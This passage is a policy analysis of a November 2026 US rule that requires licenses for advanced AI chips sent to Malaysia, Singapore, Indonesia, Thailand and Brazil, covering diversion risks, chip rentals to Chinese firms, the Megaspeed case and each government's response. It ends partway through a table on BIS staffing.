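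The second Indonesian figure is the least certain. The Straits Times lists 625 systems under an arrangement worth about $340 million, or about $544,000 per system. That is close to the price of a server with eight Blackwell chips, but the $340 million might be a rental charge rather than a purchase price.

Adding up the table's figures would not give a reliable total for any country, because the table mixes plans with orders and leaves out unreported deals. It has no figure for Singapore or Brazil. In Singapore's case, companies such as Apex may sign contracts there for chips that run in Malaysia.

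In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data center project said that operators may have signed deals for large amounts of electricity in advance, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. This is one unnamed person's rough account of future capacity, and some operators signed such deals mainly to lock in the price of power. It does not mean that Chinese companies use half of the AI chips now running in Southeast Asia.

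Malaysia's official figures are also inconclusive. The country has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but only 55 were operating in November 2026. The approved total also includes data centers without advanced AI chips.

Chinese companies need computing power abroad for ordinary business as well as for training new models. Lazada, Alibaba's online shopping company, serves customers across Southeast Asia, and a nearby data center can respond to them faster than one in China.

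The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The practice had grown since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The newspaper described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models in China.

The deals are large enough for serious training. In about a week, the 18,000 H200s in the Alibaba agreement could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Leading models now take far more computing, but a company with this many chips could run many experiments and train a large model within months. How much of each company's training takes place abroad is unknown.

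### Does renting undermine the controls?

BIS treats rental as a way around its restrictions. It said in its press release that the rule was meant to ensure that remote computing in third countries could not "circumvent" them. Republican Representative Mike Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act for a similar reason.

The argument is that if the United States wants to limit the computing power Chinese companies use to train AI, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Johor or Shanghai. A model trained in Johor can be copied to China in hours, and cutting off the chips afterward would not remove the copy.

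Others think renting out chips is much better for the United States than selling them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that regulating digital access allows more precise control. A government can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time, which it cannot do with chips a company already has in China.

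There is also a commercial argument for letting Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips. A company that rents them keeps writing its software for them and has less reason to help Huawei improve its own chips, and the rental money supports American chip design. This argument is more convincing for everyday business use than for training frontier models, where the extra computing power directly helps Chinese companies compete with American ones.

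The case for keeping rentals legal therefore depends on whether the United States can monitor Chinese customers and stop them if necessary. Megaspeed shows how hard monitoring can be. Its ownership was unclear, it blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, and journalists had to piece together its dealings with Alibaba from company filings and leaked records. An American cloud company would be easier to supervise, although it too would have to identify customers that rented through a reseller.

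The United States has more power to stop a rental by a landlord in Singapore than by one in Shanghai. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company that wants to sell shares in the United States, had leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. On November 24, the day after the blacklisting, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending the contract, according to Malaysiakini, citing Bloomberg.

But BIS acted more than two years after Apex paid its deposit. If the chips were running for much of that time, Alibaba has already had most of the benefit. The power to cut off a customer is useful only if the government learns early enough what the customer is doing. Before November 2026, neoclouds had no general duty to tell BIS who was renting their chips.

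## Why these five countries, and why in November 2026?

BIS gave the risk of diversion as its only reason for choosing Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It did not mention how many Chinese companies rent chips there, although another part of the same rule deals with such rentals. Public evidence of diversion is fairly strong for Malaysia, but there is none for Brazil, so the official reason does not fully explain the list.

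### The official reason

BIS called the risk "higher-than-normal" and "unacceptable" but did not give its evidence for each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cites general concerns that controlled equipment is reaching sensitive companies and countries without permission. The department names no Brazilian company and describes no case in Brazil.

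BIS has to meet a clearer standard when it puts a company on the Entity List. Under the EAR, it needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe the company threatens, or may come to threaten, US security or foreign policy. BIS gave the five countries no such explanation. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a Brazilian data center could not easily force BIS to produce its evidence.

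BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish. But outsiders cannot tell whether BIS listed a country because chips have gone missing there or because officials fear they will. Without published criteria, a government also has no clear way to show that its country should come off the list.

Journalists often gave a different reason for the restrictions. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes them as closing a loophole used by Chinese companies. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) says the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training AI models on the chips. Lucas's *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (2026) says both that someone might ship the chips to China illegally and that Chinese companies might use them abroad to get around US restrictions.

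The two concerns overlap more than they used to. Since November 19, renting 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to a Chinese company without a license could count as diversion even if the chips never leave the building, because diversion includes unauthorized uses. On this reading, a country with many large Chinese customers carries a high risk of diversion even if nobody has smuggled a chip out of it. BIS has not said this was its reasoning, but it explains the choice of Indonesia and Brazil better than smuggling does.

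### How well does each country fit?

The table compares the public evidence for the two concerns.

| Country | Smuggling to China | Use by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Alleged route in US criminal cases; Megaspeed's imports under investigation | The largest known deals, involving Alibaba and ByteDance |
| Singapore | Companies there bought servers that went elsewhere | Companies there signed contracts for chips in other countries |
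| Thailand | Alleged route in one US criminal case | Megaspeed racks for an unknown customer; a planned TikTok project |
| Indonesia | No direct evidence | INF Tech's arrangement for about 2,300 chips |
| Brazil | No public evidence | A planned TikTok data center |

Malaysia raises both concerns and would probably be on any such list. Thailand raises both less strongly, and Indonesia mainly raises the second.

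Singapore is a harder case because the suspicion is more about companies based there than chips located there. If a Singaporean company buys servers in Taiwan and has them sent straight to Malaysia, the supplier already needs a license because Malaysia is on the list. Listing Singapore helps only if the servers enter Singapore or change hands there.

Singapore is also a close US partner, but that was evidently not enough to keep it off the list. The EAR put it in Country Group A:6, whose members can receive some sensitive goods on easier terms. In December 2025 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains.

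Members of Congress had asked for tighter controls on two of the five countries, Singapore and Malaysia. In January 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the House select committee on China, urged the White House to consider strict licensing for Singapore unless it cracked down on shipments to China. Senator Cotton's letter later that year concerned Malaysia. When the rule came out, Moolenaar praised it for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He did not discuss the choice of countries in that statement.

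### Brazil

Brazil is the only country on the list outside Southeast Asia. Queiroz calls its inclusion preventive, because the US government has not publicly shown that any Brazilian company diverted chips. That does not explain why officials picked Brazil over dozens of other countries with no record of diversion.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's inclusion is a large data center under construction at the port of Pecém, which TikTok plans to use. The way the rule works gives this explanation some support, because until November the data center's Brazilian developer, Omnia, could have bought advanced AI chips without a license and rented the computing power to TikTok.

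The remote-access control might not have stopped that arrangement, because it exempts recommender systems. Now that Brazil is on the list, BIS can review any advanced AI chips that Omnia buys for the project, whatever TikTok plans to use them for.

If the project was the target, though, BIS could have notified individual suppliers that a particular sale needed a license. A requirement for all of Brazil also affects universities, hospitals and local cloud companies that have nothing to do with TikTok. No US official has publicly linked the listing to Pecém.

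Officials may instead have worried about where Chinese demand would go next. Brazil is trying to attract data centers with a tax incentive package called Redata, and foreign companies are interested in its energy supply, according to the Brazilian software association ABES, which Lucas cites. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Johor might well look there. But it could also look to Mexico, Chile or India, which are not on the list.

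The US may also have a political motive for including Brazil. In 2025, Trump imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and control over chip licenses would give Washington more leverage. There is no direct evidence for this motive, and it would not explain the choice of the other four countries.

The TikTok project is the best of these explanations because it is specific to Brazil and the rule would affect it, but the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

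### Countries left off the list

AI chips going to some of the missing countries already needed a license because those countries are in country group D:1, D:4 or D:5, so BIS had no need to name them again. Other missing countries are in none of these groups.

| Place | License needed because of its country group? | Reason it might have been listed |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Yes, as a member of D:1 | Already covered |
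| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states | Yes, as members of D:4 | Already covered |
| India | No | Reported server shipments to Russia |
| Taiwan | No | Center of the server trade, including servers in the Supermicro case |
| Japan | No | Reported large-scale use by Tencent |

In February 2026, Trump told Vietnam's leader, To Lam, that he would work to take the country off the restricted lists. Leaving D:1 would end the license requirement for Vietnam unless the Commerce Secretary added Vietnam to the list of five.

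The United States can require a license for AI chips and still approve sales, as it has in the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The five countries have therefore come under a system that the United States already uses to negotiate terms with foreign buyers.

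India is the most puzzling omission. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million to Russia in about five months. Some of them contained H100s or similar chips. This is more direct evidence of diversion than anything public about Indonesia or Brazil, although the destination was Russia rather than China.

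Diplomacy may explain why India isn't on the list. In a February 2026 joint statement, India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including data center processors, so a new license requirement nine months later would have been awkward.

Chinese demand alone does not explain the list, because Japan is not on it. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese neocloud Datasection. That would be several times the number in INF Tech's Indonesian arrangement. BIS's new remote-access control does cover such rentals in Japan.

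Taiwan is a special case because it builds so many of the world's AI servers. A license requirement would apply to exports to Taiwan and to transfers within it, including many ordinary deliveries from chip factories to server makers. An exception for manufacturers could reduce the disruption, as it may in Malaysia, but far more of the industry would depend on the exception in Taiwan.

Japan and Taiwan were also in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, while the five countries were in the middle tier. The new list seems to be based on whether a country is a top-tier partner, whether it already needed a license, and whether it has a known project or company that worries the US government. India fits this pattern badly.

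### The 2025 draft

In July 2025, 16 months before these requirements, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand because of suspected smuggling to China. The draft would also have formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

Officials had planned to soften the change by letting companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for several months. They had also planned exemptions to protect supply chains, since chipmakers package chips at factories in both countries. The draft did not settle what security conditions foreign data centers should meet.

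The administration never published the draft and did not explain why. Within days of the report, Malaysia announced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips, which may have reduced the pressure to act. Negotiations with China probably mattered more. Later that July, the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China while trade talks continued. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce that autumn, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

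By November 2026, the list had grown from two countries to five. The three additions match news that came out after the draft:

- **Singapore:** The New York Times drew attention to Megaspeed in October 2025.
- **Indonesia:** The Wall Street Journal described INF Tech's use of chips in Jakarta in November 2025.
- **Brazil:** TikTok announced its data center in December 2025.

This pattern suggests that officials added countries as they learned about projects and companies there. It does not prove this, because Singapore's fraud case was public before the draft, and officials may have known about the other projects before the press did.

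### Who wrote the rule?

BIS normally writes its own rules, with comments from other departments. BIS said in its announcement that the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, and the Treasury Department had written this one and directed the work on it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

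BIS credited the two bodies with authorship, and therefore responsibility, when it could have said only that it had consulted them. BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or the White House may have wanted to make clear who was in charge.

It is also unclear who chose the five countries. Johnson attributes the finding of higher risk to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has the legal authority to make it. But if the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, their officials may have picked the countries.

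China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the agencies of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft the rule. Rubio had also become acting national security adviser in May 2025, which may explain why BIS named the council and not the State Department. In the same article, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says Chinese officials think divisions within the Trump administration helped drive the new restrictions. This is her account of their views, but it fits the unusual announcement.

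### Why November 2026?

Several events came close together:

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| Sunday, November 15 | BIS announces the rule |
| Wednesday, November 18 | Trump arrives in Shenzhen |
| Thursday, November 19 | The rule takes effect; Trump and Xi hold talks |
| Monday, November 23 | BIS files the listing of Megaspeed and Apex; Nvidia reinstates Huang |

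In its announcement, BIS said that rapid advances in cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips remotely. This is a reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't explain why BIS issued it that Sunday, since Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years. BIS also needed to clear up the legal confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule, but this had been urgent since May.

**Huang's resignation and return.** Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct. He had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which cites The Hill. Three days after he resigned, BIS announced a rule aimed at the kind of business Megaspeed runs.

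The scandal cannot be the original cause of the rule. Officials could hardly have drafted the text in three days, since it runs to 132 pages and amends ten parts of the EAR. The law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. According to Bureaucracy Times, BIS did not name Megaspeed as the cause.

The scandal could still have affected the date. It drew attention to Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia was poorly placed to lobby against new restrictions. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight, which gave the administration a reason to act before lawmakers demanded answers. None of this shows that officials brought the announcement forward.

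Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. Its board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). The rule remained in force. Trump had already played down the allegations about Huang in Shenzhen, according to China Money Network, so he seems to have seen no conflict between supporting Huang and tightening chip controls.

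The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met for the third time that year. Officials could easily have waited a week to avoid friction at the summit. In 2025, they had held back export controls to protect talks with China, so their decision to go ahead this time needs explaining.

The administration may have wanted something to bargain with, or the officials who wrote the rule may have wanted it in force before Trump could concede it in the talks. The second possibility fits Garcia Herrero's account of a divided administration, but no public document shows that officials chose the date for either reason.

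*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting, although China's account of the talks mentioned more cooperation on AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could also respond by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later in November. All three are used in electronics or military equipment.

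The United States and China have until January 10, 2027 to extend their trade truce. The public comment period on the rule ends nine days later, so the administration could still change the rule, including its list of countries, as part of a deal with China.

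## How have the five governments and their data center industries responded?

All five governments said they were studying the November 2026 rule, and Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia also sought talks with Washington. Malaysia has taken the most steps of its own. Thai officials expected little effect, and Brazil's public response was brief.

Some of the economic harm began before the rule. Megaspeed's business in Malaysia drew attention about a week before BIS announced the new requirements.

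### Malaysia

On July 14, 2025, 16 months before the US rule, Malaysia began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. The requirement still applies, but companies do not need a license to import the chips, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

Smugglers who lie to customs will not apply for Malaysia's export permit, and without good import records, officials may never notice that the chips have left the country. The permit requirement also does not cover chip rentals, and Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users.

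Malaysia's government is considering a law that would close part of this gap. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, described it on November 12, four days before the US rule became public. The law would require companies planning data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

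An inspector could use a record of how many GPUs arrived to check whether they were still there. But the disclosures Johari listed do not include a data center's customers, so they would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting the chips. The disclosures apply to planned data centers, and it is unclear whether the 55 already operating would have to make them too.

The government's position on Megaspeed changed that week. On November 10, Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later, he said he could not see what law to use against a company that bought GPUs for its own data centers. On November 13, his ministry denied that it had cleared Speedmatrix and said it was checking with customs for re-exports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the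 same day that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, but that his government would cooperate if Singapore or the United States asked.

As Johari's remark on November 12 suggests, breaking US export controls is not automatically an offense in Malaysia, so prosecutors would need evidence that someone broke Malaysian law, such as by exporting chips without a permit.

On November 18, Johari said that data centers buying American GPUs must comply with US regulations. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data center services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The first request concerns the five-country license requirement, and the second mainly concerns the remote-access control.

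Johari promised to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. The rule took effect the next day with or without that communication, so an operator that waited for the ministry's notice before checking its orders could already have broken US law.

After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, the ministry said on November 24 that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which promotes and approves investments, would notify every data center operator of the listing. It would also advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, Tan reports.

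That advice is broader than the US restriction, which covers goods subject to the EAR but not the lease of an empty data center hall. It is not a legal ban, and the ministry threatened action only against companies that had broken a law. Landlords still have a strong reason to follow it because their lenders and other tenants will not want trouble with the US government.

Malaysia also has commercial reasons to cooperate with the United States without driving out Chinese companies. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion ($15 billion) in approved investments across all industries, according to Mustaffa. China and Singapore followed with about RM38 billion each.

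Malaysian businesses mostly asked for help complying. In The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026), industry leaders and economists called for clearer guidance and support from the government.

### Singapore

Singapore offered to help American investigators and asked for continued access to the chips in return. Its trade and digital ministries said on November 17 that they were studying the rule "carefully" and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that they were also exploring ways to give Singaporean businesses trusted access to the technology.

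Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, used the same phrase that day at a conference in San Francisco. She also met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for trusted access.

Neither government has defined trusted access. It could mean faster licenses for Singaporean companies that pass a security check, which BIS could offer without changing the rule. An exemption like the one for US companies would probably require an amendment.

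Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after a regional summit in Manila on November 17 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act firmly against companies that used Singapore to get around them or broke its own laws (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The government could also help US officials carry out checks on companies there, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025.

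Singapore's police can investigate a company for lying to a supplier or to customs, but a US export violation without such a lie may not break Singaporean law. They investigated Megaspeed and Alice Huang over possible false declarations about servers. Huang received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. A stern warning is neither a conviction nor a finding that she smuggled chips.

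Singapore has also complained of getting little American help with its investigations, especially in a case involving Supermicro, according to *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). Asked whether the Megaspeed affair had damaged relations, Teo said it was better to look at the whole relationship than at one part of it.

Wong was more concerned about chips used in Singapore than about chips that companies only buy through it. Tham cites 2025 statistics showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but that only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong expected some effect on transshipment, the trade in goods that pass through Singapore, but thought the country could manage it.

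The effect on that trade may be small. The EAR treat goods that pass through a country as exports to their final destination, so a stop in Singapore should not create a license requirement for a server bound for Japan. A Singaporean distributor that imports servers and resells them locally has a bigger problem, because it may need a license for each resale.

*Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72%. This figure does not show where the chips went, and neither do Nvidia's billing figures.

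### Indonesia

Indonesia's most detailed response came on November 27 from Meutya Hafid, the minister of communication and digital affairs. She announced three measures, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026):

- agreeing on a single national position with other ministries and agencies;
- enforcing existing regulations and strengthening oversight to prevent misuse of data centers; and
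- talking to US authorities about how the rule and its licenses will work.

Hafid urged data centers to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Knowing the use is more demanding, and it matches the remote-access control, under which an operator may need to know whether a Chinese customer is training a language model or recommending videos. But Hafid announced no new penalty for operators that fail to find out.

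She tried to reassure the public that the rule does not cover most AI services they use, including systems that recommend content or products. This is only partly right, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the remote-access control but not from the five-country license requirement. An Indonesian company that wants new H200s to recommend products to Indonesian shoppers still needs its supplier to get a license.

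Hafid acknowledged that the rule could create short-term uncertainty for companies building data centers, but did not estimate the cost. On December 2, the government was still studying the impact and preparing a diplomatic approach, according to Liputan6's *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi* (2026).

### Thailand

Thai officials were the least concerned. Narit Therdsteerasukdi, secretary-general of the Board of Investment, said on November 18 that the rule was unlikely to affect investment in Thailand. Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports his three reasons: Thailand's main regional competitors face the same requirement, the projects his agency approves are already transparent, and most of the big digital investors in Thailand are American.

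The last reason is the strongest, because the companies Narit named, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all qualify for the US-company exemption. The comparison with competitors is weaker, because an investor put off by licensing in Thailand can look beyond Southeast Asia to Japan or India, neither of which is on the list.

Narit also described the rule mainly as an additional reporting step. That is true of shipments to American companies, but a supplier to a Thai-owned data center needs a license, which BIS can refuse.

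Thai Commerce Minister Suphajee Suthumpun was also assessing the impact, and noted that Thailand imports few chips from the United States. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) puts the share at 0.7%. This figure is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure, because the rule also covers Nvidia servers built in Taiwan and other countries, which customs officials would not normally count as American imports.

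Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the Bank of Thailand expected a limited impact under certain conditions.

A source in the Thai technology industry was more worried, telling The Nation Thailand that Thai and other non-American data centers could face higher costs and longer waits for chips, which might delay projects or force companies to revise them. American cloud companies would have the least trouble and could win customers who want more certain access to the newest chips.

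To comply with the remote-access control, operators may need software and specialist staff to find out who owns each customer and whether the customer passes computing power on to someone else. They could also lose revenue if they turn away Chinese customers and cannot fill the space. Ordinary colocation and cloud services that do not use advanced AI chips should continue as before.

### Brazil

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government was assessing the rule's effects on November 17, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazil has shown little public sign of a more detailed response, such as a plan to tighten checks on data centers or an offer to help American inspectors. It may have less reason to make such an offer because the United States has not publicly identified any chip diversion there.

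Queiroz writes that the rule may complicate the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil wants to attract with its Redata tax incentives. If the supercomputer uses advanced AI chips, its supplier will need a license because the buyer is not American. BIS would then have to judge whether a foreign government's research machine presents a risk of diversion. Its decision would be an early test of how strictly it treats buyers with no known link to China.

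### Nvidia and its server makers

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. Partners including Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. EconoTimes reported that the companies were still working out how the new rules applied.

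For most buyers in these countries, Nvidia was only asking its partners to do what the law already required. A server maker could not lawfully send a new order to a Malaysian-owned data center without a license, and BIS had only had a week to consider applications. But if Nvidia also stopped shipments to American companies, it went further than the rule requires.

Nvidia's halt covered Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, but not Brazil. The remote-access control applies worldwide, so it cannot explain why only those four were covered. The five-country license requirement is a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because it also applies to Brazil. Nvidia may have left Brazil out because it had few orders there, or because it was especially cautious about Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed did business.

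Indonesia's communications ministry said the companies had not officially notified it of the halt.

Teoh reports that Nvidia had already required its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offered. That limit was much looser than the new remote-access control. If the 49% limit applied to chips, a partner with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, while the new control requires a license for more than about 758.

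### Local operators

YTL and DayOne, the largest local companies named in the scandal, tried to distance themselves from it. YTL denied helping to transfer chips and said the rule did not affect its colocation business. DayOne moved to end its contract with Speedmatrix.

Megaspeed, whose business depends on the chips themselves, was conciliatory before the rule came out. In a statement dated November 12, its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny" and would show that it followed US law. BIS blacklisted the company 11 days later.

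### China

In China's main public response, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the United States over the whole rule, not just the five-country requirement. The remote-access control matters more to Chinese companies than the five-country requirement, because they already needed licenses to buy these chips for their own data centers abroad.

The Thai industry source expects Chinese cloud companies operating in Thailand to consider Chinese-made chips if they cannot expand with American ones. US export controls generally do not prevent companies from installing Chinese-designed chips there, although BIS has warned that using some of Huawei's AI chips may violate US law.

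### Investment, financing and share prices

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data center and cloud computing projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2% of all approved investment.

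Approvals seem to have slowed before either the scandal or the rule. Teoh gives a figure of RM95.8 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion for each of the first two. A few very large projects can distort a single quarter, and a company may take years to spend the amount approved. Still, it would be a mistake to blame any decline in 2026 entirely on the rule.

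The table lists the main effects reported in November.

| Date | Effect | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 10–13 | YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value | The Megaspeed scandal |
| Reported November 13 | About half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers stalled | The scandal and the expected US controls |
| November 17 | Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell by almost a fifth during trading | The new rule as a whole |
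| November 24 | DayOne began telling lenders it was ending Speedmatrix's contract | The blacklisting |
| Reported November 26 | Nvidia stopped server shipments to four countries | Mainly the five-country requirement |

YTL Power's shares fell before BIS announced the rule. Investors were trying to work out how much of YTL's data center business depended on Megaspeed, although some may also have expected new US controls.

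The bankers who described the stalled financing to Teoh mentioned both licensing and US investigations. One investment banker said that a data center cannot sell computing power if the GPUs cannot enter the country, and that once the United States investigates a company, "no lender will touch you". The bankers expected delays of up to six months, until Washington clarified its policy. They spoke before the rule came out, so their estimate does not measure its effect. The rule may even have helped some projects by showing lenders that American-owned data centers would be exempt.

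The share price falls on November 17 are better evidence of how investors saw the rule. At their lowest that day, MN Holdings was down 19.35% and Critical Holdings 19.51%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. Both companies do engineering work for data centers, so investors seem to have feared that developers would build fewer of them. BIS announced both controls at once, so the share prices do not show which one worried investors more.

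The remote-access control has probably not had its full effect yet, because existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Industry estimates suggest the effect could be large. Teoh reports that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity runs ordinary servers or recommender systems, which the control does not restrict, so the control may affect much less than half of Malaysia's capacity.

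A Shanghai-based source of Mustaffa's guessed that up to half of the capacity companies have signed up to build in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, was less pessimistic and said that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. He expected developers to struggle to raise money if they rely mainly on Chinese tenants or cannot show how they would meet the US requirements.

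Thailand has about 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion) of planned data center projects, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026), which describes the limits on serving Chinese companies as the main risk to them. That figure is the value of the projects, not an estimate of losses. American companies that can import chips without a license are among Thailand's main digital investors. There are no comparable estimates of the rule's effect on data center investment in Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil.

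## Can the license requirement stop diversion, and what does it cost?

The license requirement can make diversion harder because most buyers must now explain their purchases to the US government before their chips ship. How much harder depends on whether anyone checks those explanations, and BIS checks very few buyers in person. The requirement burdens lawful buyers mainly by delaying their shipments.

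### How a license can deter diversion

Before November 19, a smuggler with a company in Malaysia had to deceive only the seller, who wanted to make the sale. Now the smuggler must usually deceive BIS and officials from other departments too. These officials can compare an application with intelligence reports and with other companies' applications, which a server maker cannot see. They can also refuse a license on less evidence than they would need to put the buyer on the Entity List. Under the license requirement, for example, Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to explain how the company would pay for its chips.

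This review works only if the officials have the right information. In 2025, GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to everything relevant to an application.

BIS could use license conditions to forbid resale, make the buyer keep the servers at one address, or make it screen its own customers. These conditions matter only if someone checks that the buyer follows them. BIS can also change or remove them later, and GAO wanted it to consult the other departments before doing so.

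The license application creates a record of how many servers should be at a site. If a license covers 100 servers at a site in Johor and an inspector finds 60, the owner has to account for the other 40. Without a license, the inspector would first have to piece together sales records from several companies. But the record helps only if someone visits the site and can tell real servers from dummies.

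Finally, lying on an application is illegal. Prosecutors would have to prove that the applicant knowingly gave false information, which is easier than proving that the chips reached China. The threat of prosecution should worry a Taiwanese server maker that depends on American technology much more than a shell company director who lives in China and never travels to a country that might extradite him.

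### Can BIS handle the work?

The table combines figures from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, a Bloomberg investigation that Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Torres Trade Law, and testimony by BIS head Kessler in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 430, down 19% since 2024 | April 2026 |
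| Enforcement positions | 299 | July 2026 |
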